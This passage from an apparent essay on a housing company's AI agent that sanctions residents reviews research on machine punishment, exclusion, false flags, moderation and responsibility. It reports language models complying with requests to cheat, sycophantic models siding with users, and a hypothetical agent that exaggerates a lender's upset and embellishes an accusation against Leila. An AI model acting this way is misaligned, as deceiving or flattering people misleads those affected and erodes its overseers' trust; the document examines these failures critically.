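In one version, the exclusive project left out the player who set the fee, so that player stood to gain from the communal project. In the other, the exclusive project left out a bystander.

| Who could benefit from the fee | Chose the communal project without a fee | Chose it with a fee |
|---|---|---|
| The player who set it | 47.2% | 47.9% |
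| A bystander | 38.5% | 55.4% |

The self-serving fee had no overall effect. It also backfired more often, with 13.4% of choosers picking the communal project only when there was no fee, compared with 4.1% in the other version. These percentages represent only about 19 and 6 people. But other participants also rated the selfish choice as less inappropriate after a self-serving fee, which suggests that the fee made selfishness look more acceptable.

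The two versions also differed in that a player who set the fee for a bystander's sake would have to pay it, so choosers may have been responding to the sacrifice as well as the motive. Either way, the housing company should not keep any late fees. If the fees went to the lender, Tom would have less reason to see them as a way for his landlord to make money.

### Whether a machine can express disapproval

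The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, expresses condemnation. This difference can affect how people behave. When the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some Israeli day-care centres fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as the price of extra childcare. Tom might likewise decide that a late fee entitles him to keep the drill.

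An agent seems poorly suited to condemn people. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, the people who punished others were angry and gave up money to do it, which showed that they cared. An agent feels no indignation and loses nothing when it rebukes someone, so its rebuke shows only that somebody set it up to send one.

An agent can arguably pass on other people's disapproval, much as a speed camera enforces a limit that a council chose. If residents voted for a rule that tools must be returned within a week, a message reminding them of that agreement expresses a norm. A message in which the agent says it is disappointed does not express one, because no one is actually disappointed.

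There is some evidence that people take a machine's sanctions seriously. In an experiment by Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, 2023), a punisher could give up a quarter of its money to make someone who had refused to share lose half of theirs. Onlookers then decided how much money to entrust to the punisher. Humans who punished gained 21 percentage points more trust than humans who didn't, and the corresponding gain for bots was 19 points. However, the bots, like the humans, gave up money to punish, which a real agent would not. The researchers measured what onlookers thought, and the person punished may see the sanction differently.

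Jois and Wagner (2021), in *What Happens When Robots Punish?*, studied people who were being punished. They had 40 people wear a wooden exoskeleton and sort coloured chips against the clock. When someone made a mistake or worked too slowly, a voice told them they were being punished and had to stop for ten seconds. In half of the rounds, the exoskeleton also locked their arms. For 20 people the robot did this by itself, and for the other 20 an experimenter pressed the button.

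In Jois and Wagner's study, people complied fully with a human's punishments in 30 of 40 rounds but with a robot's in only 21 of 40. They made about two more mistakes per round with the robot. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the authority to punish. The evidence on compliance is weak because the researchers had not planned that comparison and counted each person twice in it.

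The experimenter could press the button only when the software signalled a punishment, and so added no judgement. If the difference is real, a deployer could get more compliance just by putting a caretaker's name on the program's decisions. That would be a kind of deception and would not make the decisions fairer.

### Rewards alongside punishments

An agent can also thank people who cooperate. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had nearly 2,000 people play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their partners were machines. The table gives the machine penalty, which is the drop in contributions when players were told this.

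| What players could do after each round | Machine penalty in tokens (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward others | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish others | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish others | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions but did not eliminate the penalty. Combining them removed it, or at least made it too small to detect. As a tentative explanation, Makovi and colleagues note that people who received several rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if testing how little they could get away with. People stopped doing this when punishment was also possible.

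Players took only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, but 31% to 73% of their opportunities to reward. Among players thought to be human, being able to do both worked no better than being able to do one. Since the owner mainly wants residents to cooperate with each other, these results are a reason to let the agent thank people for returning tools and see whether that is enough before it punishes anyone.

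### Rebukes from an invented person

Some deployers will want to give the agent a human identity so that its rebukes carry more weight. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested how much the identity matters. He searched Twitter for white men who had used an anti-black slur against another user, and checked each one by hand to exclude minors and people joking with friends. He assigned the remaining 242 to either a control group or one of four kinds of rebuke.

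The rebukes came from accounts that Munger controlled and presented as ordinary users. They all sent the same short message reminding the man that his language hurt real people. Half of the accounts had a cartoon of a white man as their picture, and the other half had the same cartoon with darker skin. The account names matched the pictures. Munger also bought followers for some accounts to give them more than 500, while the others had at most ten.

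Only the white accounts with many followers clearly reduced the use of the slur. The men they rebuked used it 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group in the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. This came to an estimated 186 fewer uses in a month among 50 men. The effect was not detectable after two months.

Among the 84 men who showed their name or face, none of the rebukes reduced use of the slur, and those from black accounts with few followers increased it. Psychologists call this backlash against pressure to change *reactance*. About 30% of all the men replied, some with more abuse.

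A university ethics board approved the experiment, but the men did not consent and Munger never told them about it afterwards. He argued that a rebuke from a stranger is normal on Twitter and that revealing himself to habitual harassers would have put him at risk. His second point is good. The men also seem to have had little claim to honesty, and the people they harassed stood to benefit.

The more serious problem is that a deployer who kept whichever profile worked best would always use a white profile to rebuke white men. This would reduce racist language by relying on the idea that a white man's opinion counts for more, and it would exclude black profiles because racists react badly to them. The invented followers also deceive people about how many others listen to the account. Munger did not test an account that openly belonged to an anti-harassment group, so nobody can tell from his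 results whether the false identity was necessary.

In a later study, *Don't @ Me* (2021), Munger used accounts he controlled to rebuke people who were abusing political opponents during the 2016 American election campaign. Messages that made a moral appeal reduced incivility in the first week more than a message without one. Comparing messages is more useful to a deployer, because an openly labelled agent can also use better wording.

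### Cutting people off

Ostracism can cost people most of their earnings, though it looks milder than a rebuke because nobody has to say anything unpleasant. Under the payoffs in Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns $0.50 a round. If four of them cut their ties, this falls to $0.10, a loss of $8 over 20 more rounds in a game where the average bonus was $9.50. A deployer would have to justify fining people 80% of their income, but nobody has to justify this loss, because each neighbour decided only whether to keep one tie.

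Each neighbour was entitled to stop lending to Tom. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that people may avoid someone they think badly of and warn others about him, but he distinguishes the natural consequences of a person's faults from suffering that others deliberately inflict as punishment. If Tom's neighbours gradually tire of asking for their tools back, he faces only the natural consequences. When an agent finds every lender he might ask and prompts each of them to stop lending to him, somebody has organised his exclusion and should have to justify its total effect.

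Exclusion also hurts people in ways that the payoffs don't measure. In a 2004 experiment, Zadro, Williams and Richardson had people play a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing to them. People felt worse about themselves and less in control, even when they knew that the other players were computer-controlled. Exclusion, unlike a fine, may also fail to teach people what they did wrong. If lenders stop answering, Tom may conclude that the building is unfriendly and never connect their silence with the drill.

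An agent that keeps track of reputations can spread the exclusion further, depending on how it judges the people who deal with Tom. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* compares four rules for this:

| Rule | Someone who helps a person with a bad name | Someone who refuses to help that person |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
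| Shunning | Bad | Bad |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good |

Under all four rules, refusing to help someone with a good reputation is bad. If Tom has a bad reputation, shunning gives one to any lender he asks for a ladder, whether or not she lends it. Stern judging penalises a friend who keeps helping him. Only simple standing lets lenders refuse him and friends help him without harming their own reputations, so the owner should use that rule if the agent rates people at all.

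The same model assumes that when the artificial agent misremembers someone's reputation, every copy of it makes the same mistake. This seems realistic, and it is a drawback of using an agent to create agreement about who deserves help, because when neighbours form their own opinions, a person misjudged by some of them can still turn to the others.

The agent could also withhold only its own help, for example by no longer finding tools for Tom, and leave his neighbours alone. In their main analysis, Booker and colleagues assume that selective agents, which help only cooperators, always recognise one. Suppose instead that an agent judges people correctly with probability *a*, that its help is worth *b*, and that cooperating costs *c*. A cooperator then expects ab − c and a defector (1 − a)b, so cooperating pays if:

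a > (1 + c/b)/2

With the 2020 payoffs, where *c* is half of *b*, the agent has to be right more than 75% of the time. Below that, even a selective agent makes defecting more profitable than cooperating. An agent that is right 95% of the time is well above this threshold, but it can still treat a great many people unjustly.

### Why most of the people sanctioned may be innocent

Suppose 2% of a forum's 10,000 members break the rules, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both rule-breakers and everyone else. It will flag 190 of the 200 rule-breakers, along with 490 (5%) of the other 9,800 members. About 72% of the 680 people flagged will be innocent.

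This happens because innocent members greatly outnumber rule-breakers, so a small error rate among them produces more cases than a high success rate among the few. The result depends heavily on how common rule-breaking is:

| Members who break the rules | Detector's accuracy | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
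| 2% | 95% | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 2% | 99% | 198 | 98 | 33% |

If the agent succeeds in reducing rule-breaking, a larger share of the people it sanctions will be innocent. Its operators may then have to retire a detector that was acceptable when rule-breaking was common.

Errors also accumulate over time. If the detector checked everyone weekly and its mistakes were independent, an innocent member would have a 93% chance of at least one false flag within a year. In practice, the mistakes will probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write in a second language or who work nights and return tools at odd hours. Most members would then face a lower risk of being falsely flagged, but these people would be flagged more often.

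Even Jois and Wagner's simple sensor misread about one chip in 40, so someone who sorted 40 chips perfectly could expect about one undeserved punishment. They considered this acceptable, and it probably was, because the punishment was a ten-second pause that both groups risked equally. The tolerable error rate depends on what happens to the people flagged. A forum can send unnecessary reminders to 490 innocent people with little harm, but it should not ban them to catch 190 guilty ones.

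### What moderation on Reddit suggests

Reddit's bots already sanction people on a large scale, mostly by removing posts. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million messages telling users about such removals from 2021 to 2025. Bots sent about 10.2 million of them, and human moderators sent the rest from personal accounts or shared team accounts.

Zhou and colleagues looked at what users did next. They counted a sharp drop in posting as self-censorship, and continued posting without unusually many further removals as compliance. On average, the estimated chance of compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a personal account, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a team account. Team accounts had the highest rate of self-censorship. The researchers suspect that people take a bot's decision less personally,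 and that a faceless team makes an appeal seem hopeless.

Bots and humans on Reddit deal with very different cases, which may explain why this result appears to contradict Jois and Wagner. About 55% of the bots' messages concerned problems with the account, such as being too new to post, compared with 18% for team accounts and 15% for personal ones. A user whose account is too new can simply wait. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, and was larger for harmful content, but the humans probably still got the harder cases. The data therefore don't justify giving bots serious decisions, though they suggest that people will tolerate bots for routine matters.

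The researchers also compared the wording of the messages. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, meaning further removals, especially after harmful posts. Messages that explained the cause of the removal, and warm ones, were associated with less. Moderators may write longer messages to worse offenders, so length itself may not cause the resistance. Still, a short message that gives the reason is easy to write and unlikely to do harm. For harmful content, hardly any wording seemed to make people comply, though some seemed to make them post less. An agent that relies on well-phrased rebukes will probably achieve little with the worst offenders.

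### Safeguards and what they cost

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she reported that communities whose arrangements lasted usually began with mild sanctions and raised them for repeated or serious offences. They also had inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Raising sanctions gradually also suits an agent, because mild early steps allow people to discover mistakes before they do much harm.

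The agent should begin with a private warning and give the member time to respond. A member accused of keeping a borrowed drill, for example, may have returned it last week to a lender who forgot to record it. The drawback is that everyone can break the rules once without punishment, and a few people will take advantage of this. A person should handle threats and other dangerous behaviour immediately, without waiting for a second offence.

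The warning should explain the reason for it by naming the tool, the rule and the date. This makes errors easy to spot, but it can expose whoever complained. That hardly matters with a drill, since Tom knows whose it is. A member who reports harassment may need anonymity, and then the accused gets a vaguer explanation that is harder to answer.

A person should review each case before anyone loses access. Suppose a reviewer is also right 95% of the time and judges all 680 flagged members of the forum independently. About 25 innocent people remain flagged instead of 490, and their share of the flagged group falls from 72% to 12%. The reviewer also clears nine or ten rule-breakers, and at ten minutes a case the work takes about 113 hours. If the reviewer trusts the program and catches only half of its mistakes, 245 innocent people still lose access. Reviewers should therefore see the evidence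 before they see the program's result. A deployer who can't provide this review should limit the agent to reminders.

An appeal to someone other than the reviewer catches some of the remaining mistakes, but it can't replace review because many people won't bother to appeal or won't know how. If the forum skipped the review and one in five of the 490 innocent people appealed successfully, 392 would still be wrongly sanctioned. Guilty people will appeal too, which takes up time, and pausing sanctions during appeals lets them carry on, though that delay is harmless in a case about a borrowed drill.

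The sanction, including how other people respond to it, should also be proportionate to the offence. Suspending Tom from borrowing power tools for a month is roughly proportionate, but announcing the suspension in the group chat may not be, because neighbours might then refuse him everything, including help in an emergency. If the suspension is kept private, other lenders don't learn to be careful, and a mild sanction won't deter someone who doesn't mind it. The owner can still protect lenders by asking every borrower for a deposit.

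Every sanction needs an end date, and the agent should delete the record soon afterwards. Otherwise an uncorrected mistake could count against a resident for years. Some people will offend again after their record is deleted, and a lender will bear the loss.

Finally, Tom needs a way to end the suspension early. McKee and colleagues' learned planner raised cooperation without cutting defectors off completely, which is some evidence that people can improve if others still deal with them. Returning the drill should be enough. If he has broken it and can't afford another, he and the lender could agree on a substitute, such as a repair in her flat. A person should help them arrange it, because the agent's only information is that the drill is late.

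## Checking for harm to the group over time

The agent could be harming the group even if tools come back on time, residents do each other more favours than before, and nobody has complained. The owner can't tell from this month's favours whether residents would go on being helpful without the agent. Researchers have found several ways a useful machine can make people treat each other worse, though mostly in short experiments.

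### When a machine makes the concessions

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) provides the best evidence that a machine can stop people from giving way to each other. In its main experiment, 120 pairs of people used the internet to drive small robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Drivers earned more the sooner they reached the other end, up to $1.50 a round. A car that left the road lost 75% of its speed, so each driver wanted the other to swerve, but they crashed if neither did. Each pair played ten rounds and could share the lost earnings by taking turns to give way.

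Some cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had autosteering, which swerved at the last moment, so the driver didn't have to decide anything. Half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| | No assistance | Autobraking | Autosteering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which only one driver gave way, without messages | 34.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% |
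| Rounds in which drivers were taking turns, without messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Rounds in which drivers were taking turns, with messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% |

Autosteering prevented head-on crashes, which made driving straight the best choice whatever the other driver did. When drivers could send messages, they earned more with autosteering, about $0.65 a round compared with $0.56 without any assistance. They were no happier with their partners, however, and drivers in general were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them. Yasseri and colleagues point out that a study of immediate performance alone would have missed the loss of reciprocity.

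Incentives may not be the whole explanation. Pairs whose cars had both systems would have earned most by taking turns, but even with messages they did so in only 5.3% of rounds, compared with 24.7% for drivers without assistance.

In a supplementary experiment, Shirado and colleagues changed the cars halfway through. Fifteen pairs gained autosteering after five rounds and quickly stopped giving way. Another 15 pairs started with autosteering and then lost it. They knew it was off, but they did not give way significantly more often than if they had kept it. The test was small, and five rounds may be too few for people to adjust. The pairs that lost autosteering had also never learned to take turns, so it may have prevented the habit from forming rather than destroyed it.

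In a later experiment, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) found that a more realistic setting encouraged people to communicate and reciprocate, but that the self-centred effect of autosteering outweighed this (*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*).

Gneezy and Rustichini found that when Israeli day-care centres stopped fining parents for lateness, parents kept arriving late about as often as they had under the fine, rather than returning to their earlier punctuality. So an intervention can change what people think they owe each other, and removing it doesn't necessarily reverse that change.

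The owner faces a similar choice when two families want the courtyard on the same Saturday. The agent could tell them about the clash and leave them to sort it out, like autobraking, or allocate the slots itself, like autosteering. Allocating the slots is quicker and probably causes fewer arguments, but it removes a chance for one family to do the other a favour. That loss may be acceptable if it makes booking easier. It would matter more when someone plays music at midnight, a problem no booking system can solve, and the neighbours have no history of giving way to each other.

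### Taking advantage of a helpful machine

People may also get used to taking without giving back, because they feel little guilt about exploiting a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in nine experiments with games that people played only once. In one game, the first player could settle for 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

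When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did so when it was an AI. This wasn't because they distrusted the AI, since about 80% had expected their partner to cooperate in either case. They didn't seem to want to beat it either. In another game, where betraying a cooperative partner would have lost them points, people cooperated nearly as often with an AI (80%) as with a human (86%). People exploited the AI when doing so earned them more points, and in the last experiment, those who had exploited a cooperative partner felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

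This is not true everywhere. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game in Japan, where 56% of second players repaid an AI and 66% repaid a human, a difference that could be due to chance. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

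These findings help explain the machine penalty, but they don't show that people who exploit machines go on to exploit each other. The games were too short to test that, so it is only a prediction that a resident who never thanks the agent will stop thanking the neighbours.

The owner can avoid most of the risk of exploitation by having the agent arrange favours between residents instead of doing favours itself. Residents could then exploit only each other, and most people feel worse about exploiting a person than an agent.

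### Leaving dishonesty to the machine

Machines can also make it easier to be dishonest without feeling dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten rolls of a die and paid them 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number they reported. Some people reported the numbers themselves, while others had to instruct a program to do it.

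| How people reported the rolls | People who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could be vague. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money as someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6", but doesn't have to spell out the lie and face the fact that it is one.

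Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language. In the die game, people didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when told to cheat as much as possible, human assistants complied about 25% to 40% of the time and language models about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. The researchers used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

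Other research suggests that delegating decisions to a machine isn't always corrupting. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people facing a language model were about as generous whether another person had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation. Delegation seems most dangerous when the goal is vague and someone stands to gain personally.

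If the owner tells the agent to get as many tools back as possible, the agent might exaggerate how upset a lender is, and the owner could truthfully say that nobody had asked it to. The owner should therefore write down what the agent may not do. Köbis and colleagues found that their most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on the specific dishonest act, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness were less reliable.

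### Advice that takes the user's side

Residents will probably bring their quarrels to an agent that can talk. A lender might ask whether she was too harsh with Tom. An agent that flatters users or agrees with them too readily, which researchers call *sycophantic*, will say she wasn't.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

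Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, people imagined being in such a dispute and read either a flattering or a critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Flattery made people less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. People also felt more certain that they were right, rated the flattering replies more highly and were keener to use the chatbot again. In one experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. The flattery affected both groups about equally.

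The experiments compared flattery with disapproval but included no neutral reply, so part of the gap may exist because criticism makes people more willing to apologise. They also measured people's intentions, not whether they made up. In a longer follow-up by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, people were nearly as likely after three weeks to seek personal advice from a flattering AI as from close friends and family.

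An owner who adjusts the agent based on residents' ratings may therefore be training it to flatter them. This could be worse in a building than in a private conversation, because both sides of a quarrel may consult the same agent and each come away convinced the other should apologise. An agent that asks the lender how the month might have looked to Tom would probably get lower ratings but do more good.

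### Whether people lose moral skill

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology could weaken people's moral skills by giving them fewer chances to use them, as machines have done to many craft workers' skills. She follows Aristotle in thinking that people become fair, patient or generous through practice, much as they learn a craft. She doesn't consider the loss of moral skills inevitable, since technology could also give people more practice.

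A good neighbour has to notice when someone needs help, and to work out whether a late borrower is selfish or just having a bad month. An agent that prompts residents whenever help is needed does the noticing for them. They might do more favours and still get worse at seeing for themselves that the woman upstairs hasn't been out for a week.

The usual reply is that hardly anyone is good without support. Aristotle thought that good laws make citizens good by forming their habits. Maria Merritt argued in *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology* (2000) that people's virtues often depend on their relationships and settings, and can still be genuine. We don't usually think less of someone for writing friends' birthdays in a diary. On this view, the agent is just another support, like a cleaning rota or a strict relative.

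This reply is convincing about reminders, but a grandmother can explain why the rule exists, and a child who argues with her learns something. She will also still be there if the housing company cancels its contract for the agent. So it matters whether residents gain anything from the agent that they could use without it.

Both sides expect favours to fall after the owner removes the agent, so a fall alone would not settle this. Evidence of how far favours fall, and where, could help, because the two sides disagree about that. If residents have lost skill, they should end up doing fewer favours than people in similar buildings that never had an agent, with a larger drop the longer they had it, and they should cope worse with problems the agent never dealt with. If the agent was only a support, favours should fall to the level of the other buildings. If it taught residents something, favours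 should stay above that level.

The experiments so far are too short to decide the matter. The drivers who lost autosteering look like a case of lost skill, but they were strangers who may never have had the skill. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* studied how people pass on solutions they first learned from an algorithm. Good solutions that went against people's natural biases could disappear quickly as people copied one another, unless the algorithm showed them again. This fits the idea that people return to where they were before, though the study was about problem solving, not how people treat each other.

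### Closed clusters, conformity and people at the edge

Some harms affect the structure of a group more than the character of its members. Clusters of cooperators formed in the 2020 experiment by Shirado and Christakis, and that finding is well established, at least for that game. The idea that such clusters shut out newcomers is only a prediction, because the same 16 people played from start to finish.

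If the agent recommends only borrowers with five successful loans, someone who moved in last week can never get a first loan. The clusters might also form around traits unrelated to cooperation. Neighbours who exchange favours often share a language or have children of the same age, so an agent that keeps introducing people who already get on could gradually divide a building's residents into two groups. The owner could reduce both risks by making some introductions at random and reserving some for new arrivals.

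There is better evidence on pressure to conform, which in one study made well-behaved people behave worse. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with their neighbourhood's average. Heavy users cut down, but households that had been using less than average started to use more. Adding a smiling face to the message for low users prevented this increase. An agent that announces that the average resident lends something twice a month may likewise lead the most generous people to lend less.

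It is less clear whether machines can create such pressure by themselves. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer and colleagues seated people with a group of robots that gave wrong answers to an easy visual test. Children often gave the same wrong answers, but adults did not. An agent that reports what the neighbours do would probably influence adults more than one that only gives its own view.

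Dissenters may suffer most, though this too is a prediction. A resident might refuse to join the lending scheme because she thinks the one-week limit is unfair to shift workers. In the agent's records she looks the same as a selfish resident, since neither has lent anything. If the agent then stops introducing her to people, the other residents lose the person most likely to point out what is wrong with the rule. The games provide no evidence of this, because players had no way to dispute the rules.

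### What to measure

A housing company with many buildings could check for most of these harms. Suppose it has 40 buildings with 50 residents each, and runs the agent for six months in 20 of them, chosen at random. It then switches the agent off and keeps counting. These invented figures show favours per resident per month:

| | Before | Sixth month | Two months after switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
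| Buildings with the agent, all favours | 4.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| Buildings with the agent, unprompted favours | 4.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Buildings that never had it | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

After six months the company could report a 30% rise in favours, even though residents were doing only about half as many unprompted favours as before. The agent had prompted 3.0 of the 5.2 favours. Once the agent had gone, residents did 0.9 fewer favours a month than people in the other buildings. If each resident had done 1.1 extra favours a month throughout the six months, the total gain would be 6.6 each, and a continuing loss of 0.9 a month would cancel it in just over seven months.

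If favours had instead fallen back to 4.0, the agent would have been harmless, helping only while it was running. The company can't use the first two columns of totals to distinguish these two cases. Counting unprompted favours gives an earlier warning but not proof, because the agent may have prompted favours that people would have done anyway.

The company should tell residents about the switch-off in advance and keep anything urgent running, such as requests to check on frail neighbours in a heatwave. Residents may make a special effort for the first few weeks, so the company should keep measuring for several months.

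The company should also look at behaviour that the agent isn't involved in. If the agent deals only with tools, the company could compare how often residents take in each other's parcels or leave the laundry room in a mess over time. A fall in the number of parcels taken in would suggest that the agent had shifted people's kindness from one activity to another without increasing it overall. The caretaker may already keep rough counts, and using those would be better than watching residents more closely.

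The average also doesn't show who does the favours. If it rises from 4.0 to 5.2, a building of 50 people does 60 extra favours a month. If five obliging residents do all of them, each does 12 more and may be exhausted by the spring. So the company should count the favours each resident gives and receives, and check whether the losses fall mainly on one group, such as night workers or newcomers.

Finally, the company should count the people who leave, whether they move out, delete the app or mute the chat. Before the company introduced the agent, 50 residents did 200 favours a month. Suppose five residents who never did favours stop using the app. If the company counts only those who remain, the average rises from 4.0 to 4.4 favours each, although nobody is doing more. The company should therefore keep everyone who was there at the start in its figures, and ask those who left why. It should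 also decide before the trial which results would make it withdraw the agent for good, because a 30% rise will be hard to give up after the company has announced it.

The owner of a single building has no comparison group, but could still switch the agent off for one month in every six and see whether residents keep lending. One bad month would prove little, but if lending collapses every time, the residents have probably come to depend on the agent.

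## Assigning responsibility and overseeing the agent in use

Checking for harm is useful only if somebody has to act on the results. Otherwise a small mistake can do a lot of damage without anyone being obviously at fault.

Suppose a housing company runs its agent in 20 buildings while a university team studies the results. In one building, Leila borrows a ladder from Ruth and returns it on time, but Ruth forgets to close the loan in the app. Five weeks later, the agent writes to nine lenders and offers to take Leila off their lists. The language model behind the agent adds that she "tends to hang on to things", although the app shows no other late loans. Six accept. Two of them used to carry Leila's shopping upstairs because she has a bad back, and they stop doing that too. She spends €90 on deliveries before anyone discovers the mistake six weeks later.

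| Contributor | What they did | What they can say in their defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Forgot to close the loan | Nobody told her what an open loan could lead to |
| Model provider | Supplied a model that embroidered the facts | The company had told the model to be persuasive |
| Housing company | Let the agent accuse borrowers without a human check | It didn't know the record was wrong |
| Messaging platform | Carried the messages, and sent a form reply when Leila reported them | The agent's account was properly labelled |
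| Volunteer moderators | Deleted Leila's protest from the group chat | They delete all personal disputes |
| University ethics committee | Advised that a person check every accusation | The company was free to ignore the advice, and did |
| Six lenders | Dropped Leila without asking her | They may lend to whomever they like |

All of these defences are at least partly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex a system of people and machines is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it does. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which examines how AI agents behave among people and other agents, leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the agent's owner, the user who triggered its action or the organisation that deployed it.

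### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody is to blame when an agent causes harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

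A machine that learns upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while it is running. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a better programmer could not have prevented it, because the lift learns by trial and error and some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for such a machine's actions, but that society can't do without learning machines.

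The argument has some force in Leila's case. Nobody at the housing company could have known that the agent would accuse her in particular. But the company could easily have foreseen that some lenders would forget to close loans and that the agent would then accuse innocent people. Matthias doesn't accept statistical knowledge as an answer, because it gives no certainty about any single case. But a man who throws bottles off a roof isn't excused because he doesn't know whom he will hit.

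Matthias's claim that society can't do without these machines is also much weaker here. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where no expert is available to check its results. The housing company has a caretaker who could knock on Leila's door, and residents can manage without an agent that tracks down ladders. A deployer who runs an unpredictable machine that people don't need has chosen the risk and should be held responsible for it.

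Blame is only one part of responsibility. Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody can owe Leila €90, an explanation and a correction sent to all nine lenders. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold an AI, or an associated entity such as its owner, accountable for serious harm. Holding the agent itself accountable would do little for Leila, since the agent has no money and can't be sorry, and might help the company avoid responsibility.

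### What people must be able to do

The most developed reply to Matthias, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), explains how people can keep enough control to remain responsible. The paper is mainly about weapons, but its account is meant to apply to other machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on has very little control. They set two conditions for meaningful control, which they call tracking and tracing.

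*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant facts and human reasons, and would respond differently if they changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. The agent has the same fault. The company wants to warn lenders about people who keep things, but the agent identifies people whose loans are still open in the app. These are usually the same people, but Leila was an exception.

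*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects. That person may have made the crucial choice much earlier, as a drunk driver did by deciding to drink.

For the same reason, operators have a duty to check in advance that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who neglects this check and later finds himself locked into a system that won't let him avoid a collision. The housing company could have run a similar check in an afternoon by returning a ladder, leaving the loan open and seeing what the agent did.

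These conditions don't guarantee a good outcome, because people with full control of a system can still use it for bad ends. Since tracing requires only one person, an organisation might choose a junior employee to take the blame. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by requiring that a person's responsibility match their ability and authority to control the system, so a caretaker who can't switch the agent off should not be held responsible for it.

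### Who should answer for Leila's case

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act for people, suggests giving responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. In Leila's case, that is the housing company. It decided that the agent could accuse people, relied on records that it knew lenders filled in by hand, and rejected the one safeguard that would probably have caught the mistake.

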